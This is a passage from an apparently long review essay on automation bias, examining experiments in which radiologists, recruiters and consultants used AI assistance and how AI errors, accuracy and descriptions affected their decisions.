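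AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that influenced its output. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw the altered advice before making up their minds followed it 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. On unaltered cases, accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. How often radiologists followed bad advice measures overreliance, not error-induced loss, so these figures do not give a break-even accuracy.

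### Real errors and experienced readers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used 60 mammogram cases on which Lunit, a commercial product, had made real rather than invented mistakes at an unusually high rate. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged the cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the software. On the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with its help. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases, 0.44 instead of 0.47, which suggests a less thorough search.

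It is harder to explain why specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the 14 healthy women whose mammograms the software had wrongly marked. The reason may be the threshold for a prompt, since the software displayed any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman whose three prompts scored 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on her mammogram when they read alone, but only two did with the AI. A low score on the spot that worried them may have reassured them, so readers may have taken a prompt that counted as an error in the study as fairly good advice.

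The proportional loss on missed cancers was about the same in Taib's study as in 2004, although the software was two decades newer. In 2004, readers with CAD lost 21 of the 54 points that unaided readers scored on unmarked cancers, or 39%. Taib's readers lost 32 of 71 points, or 45%. This is weak evidence that better AI doesn't change L, because the images and readers differed. Taib's readers also had little experience of working with AI, so they had had less time to become complacent.

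Experience seems to protect readers better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries on brain scans with and without AI. Among scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when reading alone and 23.3% with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. An expert can inspect and dismiss a false mark but has nothing to examine when a mark is missing. Taib's experienced readers fit that account. Bernstein's radiologists do not fit it well, because they readily followed false alarms even when a box showed them where to look. The Swedish doctors do not fit it well either, because the most experienced among them lost the most.

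### Why average gains were small

Studies of average performance have had mixed results. HealthDay (2025) reports a study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues in which AI support made 12 breast screening radiologists more accurate. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement for radiologists with AI assistance. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), radiologists included the right diagnosis among their three candidates in 78.3% of imaging studies with help from GPT-4 and 75.4% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

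The most thorough attempt to explain such results is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability that a finding was present and decided whether to follow it up. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The AI, a research model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and never saw a clinical history. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

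The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, because losses in some cases offset gains in others. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve their accuracy.

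Agarwal and colleagues compared this behavior with ideal updating. Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In their model, a radiologist who sees an AI prediction ends up with

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(own odds).

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often it gives this prediction when the finding is present and how often it does when the finding is absent. An ideal updater has b and d both equal to 1, and calculates the ratio only among patients who look the same to them, to avoid counting the same information twice. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, with an estimated b of 0.26 and d of 0.88. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

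Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and a radiologist gives one patient a 20% chance of having it while the AI gives 40%. The AI's odds, 2 to 3, are six times the odds for patients in general, 1 to 9. If the radiologist treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence and gave it full weight, they would multiply their own odds of 1 to 4 by six and arrive at 60%. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI and full weight on their own opinion, they arrive at 28%. But suppose the AI usually gives 70% or more when a shadow looks faintly suspicious to this radiologist and the finding is really there. A prediction of 40% is then a reason for doubt, and the right answer might be 15%, so the radiologist should have lowered their estimate instead of raising it.

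When the AI's prediction lay between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, where ideal updating would have lowered them. In the cases where double counting should push people the wrong way, the AI's predictions increased radiologists' average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ideal updating would have reduced it by 0.085. Underweighting can't produce such harm, because a person who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, only not far enough. It explains why gains were small, but double counting is needed to explain the losses. This is a real-world instance of the overlap problem that the Bayesian model of human-AI collaboration predicted. The researchers did not preregister their comparison of models, but the drop in accuracy when the AI was uncertain does not depend on it.

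Radiologists can give an AI too little weight on average and still readily follow its wrong results, as Dratsch's and Bernstein's readers did. If the AI is usually right, a reader who adopts a third of its wrong answers, and not many more of its right ones, follows it too often when it errs and too seldom overall. Such a reader lacks a way to tell when the AI is wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the best way to assign each case to a radiologist alone, the AI alone, or a radiologist with the AI, based on the AI's prediction and the cost of the radiologist's time. The best policy sent most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to both together. If radiologists had updated ideally on the AI's predictions, many more cases would have gone to both. Incentives for accuracy did not significantly change the AI's effect, so the radiologists' mistakes do not seem to come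 from a lack of effort.

### Differences between radiologists

Of the radiologists, 48% did improve with the AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which ones, using data on 140 participants in the same experiment. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts', on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all findings, the AI's effect ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. The radiologists' average errors without AI ran from about 6 to 14 points, so the AI could noticeably change how someone ranked among colleagues in accuracy. On whether an X-ray was abnormal, effects ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 better.

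Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Unaided skill did not predict it reliably either, which contradicts the common belief that AI helps weaker performers most. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some cases without AI will probably do better on the same cases the next time, with or without help, and a study can easily mistake that improvement for a benefit of AI. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship between skill and benefit when they measured both on the same cases, but it was no longer significant when they used separate cases.

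The size of the AI's mistake mattered much more.

| Error in the AI's prediction | Effect on the radiologist's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points better |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 worse |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 worse |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 worse |
| Over 80 | 16.8 worse |

These errors came from a real system on an ordinary mix of cases. The smallest errors covered 176,130 judgments and the largest only 371, which shows why an average can stay near zero while some patients fare badly. The trend reversed for two findings, consolidation and bacterial pneumonia. Predictions that were too low did less harm than predictions that were too high, the opposite of what Taib and colleagues found in mammograms. An AI's failure to flag something may therefore be most dangerous when the reader must search for something small.

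### Screening trials in routine use

Unlike these experiments, some screening programmes have used AI in daily work, most notably in the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists also saw the software's output as decision support.

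An expert panel summarizes the trial's results in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). With the AI, the programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, an increase of 29%, with no significant rise in false positives. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The reading workload fell by 44%, mainly because most mammograms no longer went to a second radiologist. In the latest results, the rate of interval cancers, which become apparent between a negative screening and the next appointment, was 12% lower with the AI. The trial was designed to show that this rate would not be meaningfully worse, and the drop could be due to chance. Sensitivity rose significantly, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

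This success is surprising if AI misleads readers as badly as the experiments indicate. Part of the explanation is that the net effect depends on how often the software misses cancers. In Taib's test, the software missed 14 of the 40 cancers, and readers lost 32 points on those. To break even, they would have needed to gain 17 points on the other 26. If the software had missed one cancer in ten, a gain of less than four points would have been enough.

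A trial also measures only the net effect. Suppose that, for every 100 interval cancers in ordinary screening, AI-assisted radiologists catch 20 at screening but miss eight other cancers that two unaided radiologists would have found. Interval cancers then fall by 12%, the same as if the assisted radiologists had caught 12 and missed none. MASAI randomized women but could not control when the AI erred, so its main results cannot distinguish these possibilities. The experiments control the errors and can therefore separate gains from losses, but they reveal little about how often such errors arise in practice.

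The interval cancer rate is also a poor measure of overreliance, because most of these cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up about 30% of cancers in screened women. Some grow quickly after a clean mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and, even in hindsight, found nothing on 69% of them. If an AI misses such a cancer, there is no error-induced loss, because an unaided reader would have missed it too.

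The baselines also differ. Experiments compare the same reader with and without AI, while MASAI compared a pair of radiologists with a workflow that used the second radiologist only for the riskiest cases, those scored 10. Some of MASAI's benefit may come from that reallocation rather than from better individual decisions. The workflow is also vulnerable when the software gives a cancer a low score, because only one radiologist reads that mammogram, with reassuring output from the software. Readers missed cancers under these conditions in 2004 and again in Taib's study.

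In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score exceeded a threshold, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readings were found to be superior to the usual two, and this gain cannot have come from radiologists deferring to the AI at the reading stage. Nor could a low AI score lead a radiologist to dismiss a suspicion while reading. The workflow does not save any first readings, but it fits Agarwal and colleagues' calculation that people and AI often do better when they judge separately.

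Experiments may understate the loss in routine work. Half of the patients in Bernstein's and Pesapane's experiments had cancer, as did two thirds in Taib's, so readers had good reason to keep looking. Radiologists in a programme such as the German one read hundreds of images a week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, and most show no sign of cancer. An AI that calls nearly all of them clear is nearly always right, and automation researchers found that people monitor worst in that situation. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes an editorial on Taib's study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each clinic regularly test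 its AI on a separate set of its own cases.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a commercial mammogram reader on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which surface after a negative screening, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update therefore gave radiologists more support on cancers they were already finding, but not on interval cancers.

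## Recruiters given better and worse algorithms, 2022

Most of the experiments with radiologists tested a single AI, so they cannot show whether people become less careful as their AI improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, tested this by giving similar professional recruiters better and worse AIs for the same work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he argues that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions, because a recruiter who expects the AI to be right stops checking. This is a case of effort crowd-out, a fall in human attention or work that comes from the assistant's presence or quality.

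### When checking is worth the effort

Dell'Acqua starts with a mathematical model. A recruiter must decide whether to interview an applicant, who is either good enough or not. Suppose half of all applicants are good enough. The AI gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1, with probability density a·s^(a−1) for good applicants and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for the others. The number a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the scores are useless. As a grows, good applicants' scores move towards 1 and the others' towards 0. A recruiter who interviewed only the applicants with scores above one half would be right with probability 1 − (1/2)^a, which is 75% when a is 2.

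The recruiter can also check an application, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and checking subtracts C from the payoff. If C is 0.2, checking yields a certain 0.8, so it is worthwhile only when the AI's answer has less than an 80% chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an applicant with score s is good are (s/(1−s))^(a−1). The recruiter rejects without checking when these odds are below 1 to 4, meaning s/(1−s) is below 0.25^(1/(a−1)), and interviews without checking when the odds are above 4 to 1.

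The recruiter makes a mistake only when a good applicant scores below the lower cutoff or one who isn't good scores above the upper cutoff. The probability of a mistake is the lower cutoff raised to the power a. When a is 2, the lower cutoff is 0.2 and the recruiter makes a mistake on 4% of applicants. When a is 3, the lower cutoff is one third and the error rate is 3.7%.

| Precision a | AI alone | Share of the AI's errors the recruiter accepts | Recruiter with AI | Recruiter with AI, if checking is right 80% of the time |
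|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1.5 | 64.6% | 4% | 98.6% | 74.8% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 16% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
| 2.5 | 82.3% | 24% | 95.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 30% | 96.3% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 39% | 98.8% | 97.3% |

The fourth column shows Dell'Acqua's result. As the AI improves from 64.6% to 82.3%, the recruiter's accuracy falls from 98.6% to 95.7%, and it recovers only when the AI improves further. In his proof, accuracy is perfect at both extremes, because the recruiter checks everything when the AI is useless and nothing needs checking when it is perfect. Between these extremes, the recruiter accepts some wrong answers, so accuracy must fall and then rise.

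Without an AI, this recruiter would check every application and always be right. The AI therefore saves effort but brings no routine gain in accuracy, and every wrong answer the recruiter accepts is an error-induced loss. That loss grows steadily with the AI's precision, from 4 points to 39. The recruiter is still behaving sensibly, because the average payoff, after subtracting the effort of checking, rises from 0.81 to 0.88 over the range where accuracy falls. The outcome is worse only for an employer who cares about accuracy and not about the recruiter's effort.

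The dip depends heavily on the assumption that checking always brings the right answer. If checking is instead right 80% of the time and the recruiter goes by the result, checking is worthwhile only when the AI's answer has less than a 60% chance of being right. The last column shows that the recruiter's accuracy still falls with a weak AI, from 80% with a useless one to 74.8% with one that is right 64.6% of the time. It then rises to 80.0% with a 75% AI and 89.4% with an 87.5% AI. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is a simplification, and says that without it the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped and the tension would remain. In this example it remains only for AIs that are less accurate than the recruiter.

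A second theorem concerns people who underrate the AI. If the AI's precision is 3 but the recruiter believes it is 2, they check about half of the applications instead of a quarter, and their accuracy rises from 96.3% to 99.2%. Mistrust improves decisions here because the model again assumes that checking never fails. Dell'Acqua notes that the model rules out people who wrongly prefer their own judgment to a better AI's.

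### The experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from an online freelancing platform. All had at least a year's recruitment experience, and 89% were based in the United States. They charged an average of $40.25 an hour and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The recruiters clicked buttons to open sections of the application, such as education, so that Dell'Acqua could record their clicks as well as the time they took.

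He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes a mathematics test, so he would know which decisions were right. He told the recruiters to judge applicants on mathematical ability alone. A decision was correct if the recruiter invited an applicant who scored above a set threshold or rejected one who scored below it.

Each recruiter was randomly assigned to one of four conditions: no AI, an AI that was right on about 75% of applicants, one that was right on about 85%, or a perfect one. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers wrote algorithms to predict mathematical ability from the same survey. The 85% AI was the best of these algorithms, and the 75% AI combined two average ones. The perfect AI gave the right answer instead of predicting it. The instructions told recruiters what percentage of applicants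 their AI got right.

Each recruiter judged the first four applications alone, then practiced on the next eight with the assigned AI. After each of these twelve decisions, the recruiters learned whether they had been right. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they received no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 5,184 decisions by 162 people.

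### What the recruiters did

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The 75% AI raised recruiters' accuracy by 3.1 points, which is statistically significant, and the 85% AI raised it by 2.1 points, which is not. The theory depends on the difference between the two AIs, which was one point (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with the 85% AI being anywhere from about two points better for recruiters than the 75% AI to about four points worse.

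The evidence for the headline claim comes from the other measure of accuracy. Recruiters rated their confidence in each decision on a five-point scale, and Dell'Acqua combined this rating with the decision into a ten-point score. An extremely confident recruiter got 10 if right and 1 if wrong. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored 0.21 points higher than those with the 85% AI, with a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for the recruiters' experience and their accuracy on the first four applications. A recruiter can improve this score without making better decisions, by being more confident when right or less confident when wrong. An employer choosing whom to interview would care mostly about the decisions.

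Recruiters' behavior differed much more than their accuracy. They followed the 85% AI far more often than the 75% AI, and spent about ten seconds longer on each application with the 75% AI than they did unaided. The number of clicks did not differ significantly, so the extra time did not go into opening more of the application. It may have gone into comparing the AI's recommendation with what was already on the screen.

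Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and opened as many sections. The times therefore do not support the suggestion, in the image of falling asleep, that the better AI made recruiters lazier than they would have been alone. The 75% AI made its users work harder than usual. Effort crowd-out therefore appears only when the two AIs are compared, and the experiment cannot show whether people given the better AI relaxed or people given the worse one became suspicious.

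The recruiters with the perfect AI did not fit the model well. They had been told it was more than 99% accurate, so they could have accepted every answer at once. Instead, they took as long as people working alone and rejected 15% of its recommendations, all of which were correct. Recruiters therefore sometimes relied on the AI too little, as well as too much.

### Right and wrong advice

The paper does not report how recruiters did on the applications where their AI was wrong, but the published figures allow an estimate. The 85% AI was wrong on about 15 of every 100 recommendations. Its users followed 73.9 of the 100 and made 74.4 correct decisions, meaning they followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. Those two totals are both possible only if recruiters accepted about 7 of the 15 wrong recommendations and 67 of the 85 right ones. By the same reasoning, users of the 75% AI accepted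 about 1 of its 25 wrong recommendations and 52 of its 75 right ones.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 75% AI | 69% | 5% |
| 85% AI | 78% | 48% |

This fits the automation researchers' findings on reliability, and the direction matches the model, in which recruiters accept more of a better AI's errors. But people who scored 72% alone apparently got 95% of decisions right on the applications that misled the 75% AI, which is hard to believe unless its mistakes were easy for a person to spot. The 85% AI, the best of about 400 algorithms, probably made its errors on applicants who were harder to judge. Some of the gap between 5% and 48% may therefore reflect differences in the applicants rather than in the recruiters' attention, as with the eardrum photographs in the Swedish study.

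The published tables do not include the unaided recruiters' accuracy on the applications each AI got wrong, so the error-induced loss cannot be calculated. Recruiters using the 85% AI accepted 48% of its errors, which caused no loss if unaided recruiters were right on 52% or less of those applications.

### Experience and practice

Dell'Acqua attributes the advantage of the 75% AI to experienced recruiters. About 72% of the recruiters reported considerable experience in the field. The 75% AI improved their accuracy by 3.1 points and the 85% AI by 1.0, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 points from the 75% AI and 2.5 from the 85% AI. The perfect AI improved accuracy by 10.9 points for experienced recruiters and 16.8 for the less experienced. Dell'Acqua suggests that experts are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it never is.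 That is plausible, but the standard errors in the two imperfect-AI conditions are about 1.7 to 3.8 points, so the differences between the subgroups could easily be noise.

The paper's summary also states that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work better with it and improved, but the results for the two halves of the main task do not support this. The 75% AI added 3.3 points in the first 16 applications and 3.1 in the last 16, while the extra time it took fell from 12.5 seconds to 7.8. Recruiters with no AI also improved, from 70.9% to 73.8%.

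### The popular version

The experiment became well known through *Co-Intelligence*, a bestselling book by the business professor Ethan Mollick. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the book as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all." The comparison with no AI is wrong, because recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those without AI on both measures of accuracy, though not by enough to rule out chance. An excerpt from the book on Big Think also says that recruiters with the worse AI improved their skills, which the comparison of the two halves contradicts.

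HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Dell'Acqua's own institution, avoids the mistake about no AI. However, it calls the results "clear and striking" and does not mention that the numbers of correct decisions were statistically indistinguishable. It sensibly adds that Dell'Acqua does not recommend using worse AI. He advises designing the system so that people stay attentive where their attention is useful.

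### Collins's objections

Jason Collins, who writes about behavioral science, argues instead that the experiment shows employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one rather than try to keep them attentive. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time, but the actual recruiters overrode it often enough to lower their accuracy to 74%. Recruiters with the 75% AI were as accurate as it would have been alone.

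He is right about this task, but people had little to contribute to it. They saw a few facts from the same survey used to build the algorithms, and they had to ignore everything except mathematics. Dell'Acqua writes that the tension between AI quality and effort matters most where workers know something the machine does not, for instance from talking to an applicant. He adds that applicants can tailor a CV to get past software, which gives an employer a reason to keep a person involved. Recruiters in his experiment had neither advantage, so it can't show how much attentive recruiters contribute when they do.

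Collins also objects to how the instructions described the AIs. They said the 85% AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes," and that the company was "very pleased" with it. For the 75% AI, the corresponding phrases were "well," "some mistakes," and "pleased." The recruiters might have responded to any of these phrases rather than to the accuracy, and Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect. If so, an employer could give recruiters the 85% AI with the 75% AI's description and get both the better advice and the extra attention. He proposes repeating the experiment with the descriptions and accuracies mixed.

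Some evidence suggests that the way an AI is described affects how carefully people check it. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who were told that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who received only general information. Telling participants that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect. Participants who checked more thoroughly tended to choose more suitable applicants, but they may have been better judges anyway.

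Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a description of the AI and eight practice applications with feedback, but eight is very few for telling 85% accuracy from 75%. If the errors fell at random, about 27% of recruiters with the 85% AI would have seen no error during practice, compared with 10% of those with the 75% AI. Manzey and colleagues found that a single failure changes people's behavior more than a run of correct advice does, so some of the difference in how closely recruiters checked might come from whether they happened to see a mistake.

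Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would reappear in a new experiment, because the two AIs were similar and the p-value was just at the conventional limit. He is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort, which were much larger. Nobody seems to have run the replication he asked for. Dell'Acqua registered both measures of accuracy before the experiment, but the registration was under embargo, so Collins could not compare it with the paper. The HBS AI Institute still cites the study as a working paper from 2022.

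### Other experiments with recruiters

An experiment in France compared wrong advice with no advice on the same applicants, which Dell'Acqua's paper does not do. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, asked 694 people who take part in hiring to compare two fictitious applicants for an HR manager job, one clearly better suited than the other. Some saw no recommendation. Others saw a recommendation for either the better or the worse applicant, from either a human expert or an algorithm.

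Without advice, 35.8% of participants ranked the worse applicant first. With wrong advice from the algorithm, 55.4% did, an error-induced loss of about 20 points. The routine gain was much smaller. Right advice did not significantly change how far apart participants scored the two applicants. Overall, 56.1% of participants with an algorithm chose the better applicant. If equal numbers received right and wrong advice, about 68% of those with right advice chose the better applicant, compared with 64.2% of those without advice. With a gain of about 3 points and a loss of 20, the algorithm would need to be right about 85% of the time to break even. That figure is only a rough guide because the estimate of the gain is imprecise.

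Participants said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, yet the expert's wrong advice misled them much less than the algorithm's. When the expert was wrong, 40% chose the worse applicant. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that people may have thought the algorithm had noticed something they missed. More experienced recruiters were more likely to follow the algorithm's wrong advice, the reverse of what Dell'Acqua reported. A difference between the experiments may explain this. The French participants judged one pair of applicants and got no feedback, so even experienced recruiters could not learn that the algorithm made mistakes.

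Other experiments have tested whether recruiters would catch a biased AI, as European law expects of people who oversee AI in hiring. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose whom to hire or lend to. One AI, trained purely for accuracy, favored men and Germans, while another was trained to be fair. Professionals followed the two equally often, in 55% of cases according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, and the biased AI shifted their choices against women and Italians. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew their AI's overall accuracy and adjusted to it, but people may find it much harder to notice a bias that nobody has pointed out.

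Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a similar effect with 528 people who were not professional recruiters. Participants chose three of five applicants to interview. The researchers had matched the résumés for quality but given them names and club memberships that suggested different races. With no AI, or with an AI that recommended each group equally, participants chose White and non-White applicants at about the same rate. When the AI favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even though they had a low opinion of the AI's recommendations. Because the applicants were equally qualified, the experiment measured the AI's influence and not a loss of accuracy.

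Results are more favorable when the AI gathers information and leaves the judgment to a person. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were in customer service, according to Chicago Booth. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%. *Better Together* (2025) describes two field experiments in which recruiters who had reports from AI interviews picked finalists who passed the last interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. In these studies the AI worked at an early stage of the task, where automation researchers expected failures to do less harm. But neither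 study introduced errors to test that, and the gains in *Better Together* come partly from the interviews, which contain information that résumés lack.

Data from actual hiring give Collins's side some support. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites a 2018 study of 15 companies in which managers who more often overrode the results of a job test hired people who did worse on average. The overrides may not have caused the worse hires, since managers may make more exceptions when good applicants are scarce. *A Brave New World of Hiring* followed applicants after a field experiment and found that an AI assessment predicted their later success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did.

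In actual hiring, recruiters can also choose whether to use the AI, a choice that most of these experiments remove. At the job site Jobindex, the setting of *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters decide for each vacancy whether to look at the AI's suggested candidates, often based on how hard they think the job is to fill. If they use the AI mostly for certain kinds of vacancy, its accuracy on an average application is a poor guide to the errors they will encounter.

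*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* calls for experiments that randomly vary what recruiters see, include an unaided group, and record decision times, corrected errors and the severity of remaining errors. Dell'Acqua's experiment already used random assignment, included an unaided group and recorded decision times. In August, Ali (2026, *AI Integration in Hiring*) registered a trial that will compare recruitment with and without an AI that screens CVs before recruiters review them, and will track how the people hired perform at work. The trial has no results yet, and its registered design does not compare a better AI with a worse one.

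## Consultants on tasks GPT-4 could and could not do, 2023 to 2026

Dell'Acqua told his recruiters how often their AI was right. People who use a general-purpose chatbot have no such figure, because its accuracy depends on the task. He and eight colleagues next tested what happens when consultants at Boston Consulting Group use the same chatbot for work it does well and for work it gets wrong. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) first reported the results as a working paper. A revised version with a new set of grades appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in 2026.

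The jagged frontier is the uneven boundary of AI ability, where tasks that look equally hard to people fall on different sides. A language model might produce good marketing ideas but fail at basic arithmetic, and its users have no obvious way to know in advance. The researchers use the term in two senses. The first is the boundary between tasks the AI can and can't do, and the second is the boundary between tasks on which AI improves people's work and tasks on which it makes their work worse. These boundaries can differ. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, for example, people's accuracy did not measurably fall on the questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong. In the second sense, a task outside the frontier causes a loss by definition, so the informative results are how large the loss is and whether professionals avoid it.

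### A shoe launch and a clothing company

The 758 participants were about 7% of the firm's consultants who do not manage others. They were highly selected, since the firm hires about 1% of its applicants. They also had reasons to try hard, because honest effort counted toward their annual bonus, the bottom 5% of performers lost that credit, and supervisors learned who finished in the top 20%.

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to a product-development exercise and 373 to a business case. Everyone first did a similar exercise alone, as a measure of skill. For the main exercise, about a third had no AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts.

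In the product-development exercise, consultants had 90 minutes to work through 18 steps, inventing a shoe for a neglected market and planning its launch. They listed at least ten ideas, chose one, divided the market into segments, wrote slogans and drafted a press release. The last step, an outline for a long magazine article, was meant to fill any remaining time. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on these steps.

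The business case was about an invented clothing company, Kleding, which had one brand each for men, women and children. Consultants had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words advising the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They worked from a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the meaning of its figures, so using both would lead to a different conclusion from using the spreadsheet alone. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion when given the instructions, the spreadsheet and the notes.

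| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: time to reach the last step | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| Clothing: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Clothing: time spent | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Clothing: coherence of the note (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

### The gain on the shoe launch

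Three business-school students graded each answer without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 raised the average grade by 30%, or 34% with guidance. Consultants with GPT-4 also completed about 12% more steps and reached the last step about 25% sooner.

Every set of graders found a gain, but its size varied. When design students with footwear experience graded all 18 steps, the gain was 36% without guidance and 39% with it. When similar students judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were 12% and 14%. GPT-4 gave much higher grades to unaided work, and the gains under its grading were 17% and 19%. The 2023 working paper had reported larger gains, of 38% and 42.5%, based on two graders per answer and a lower unaided average of 4.10. Its headline figure of more than 40% became 32% in the published version.

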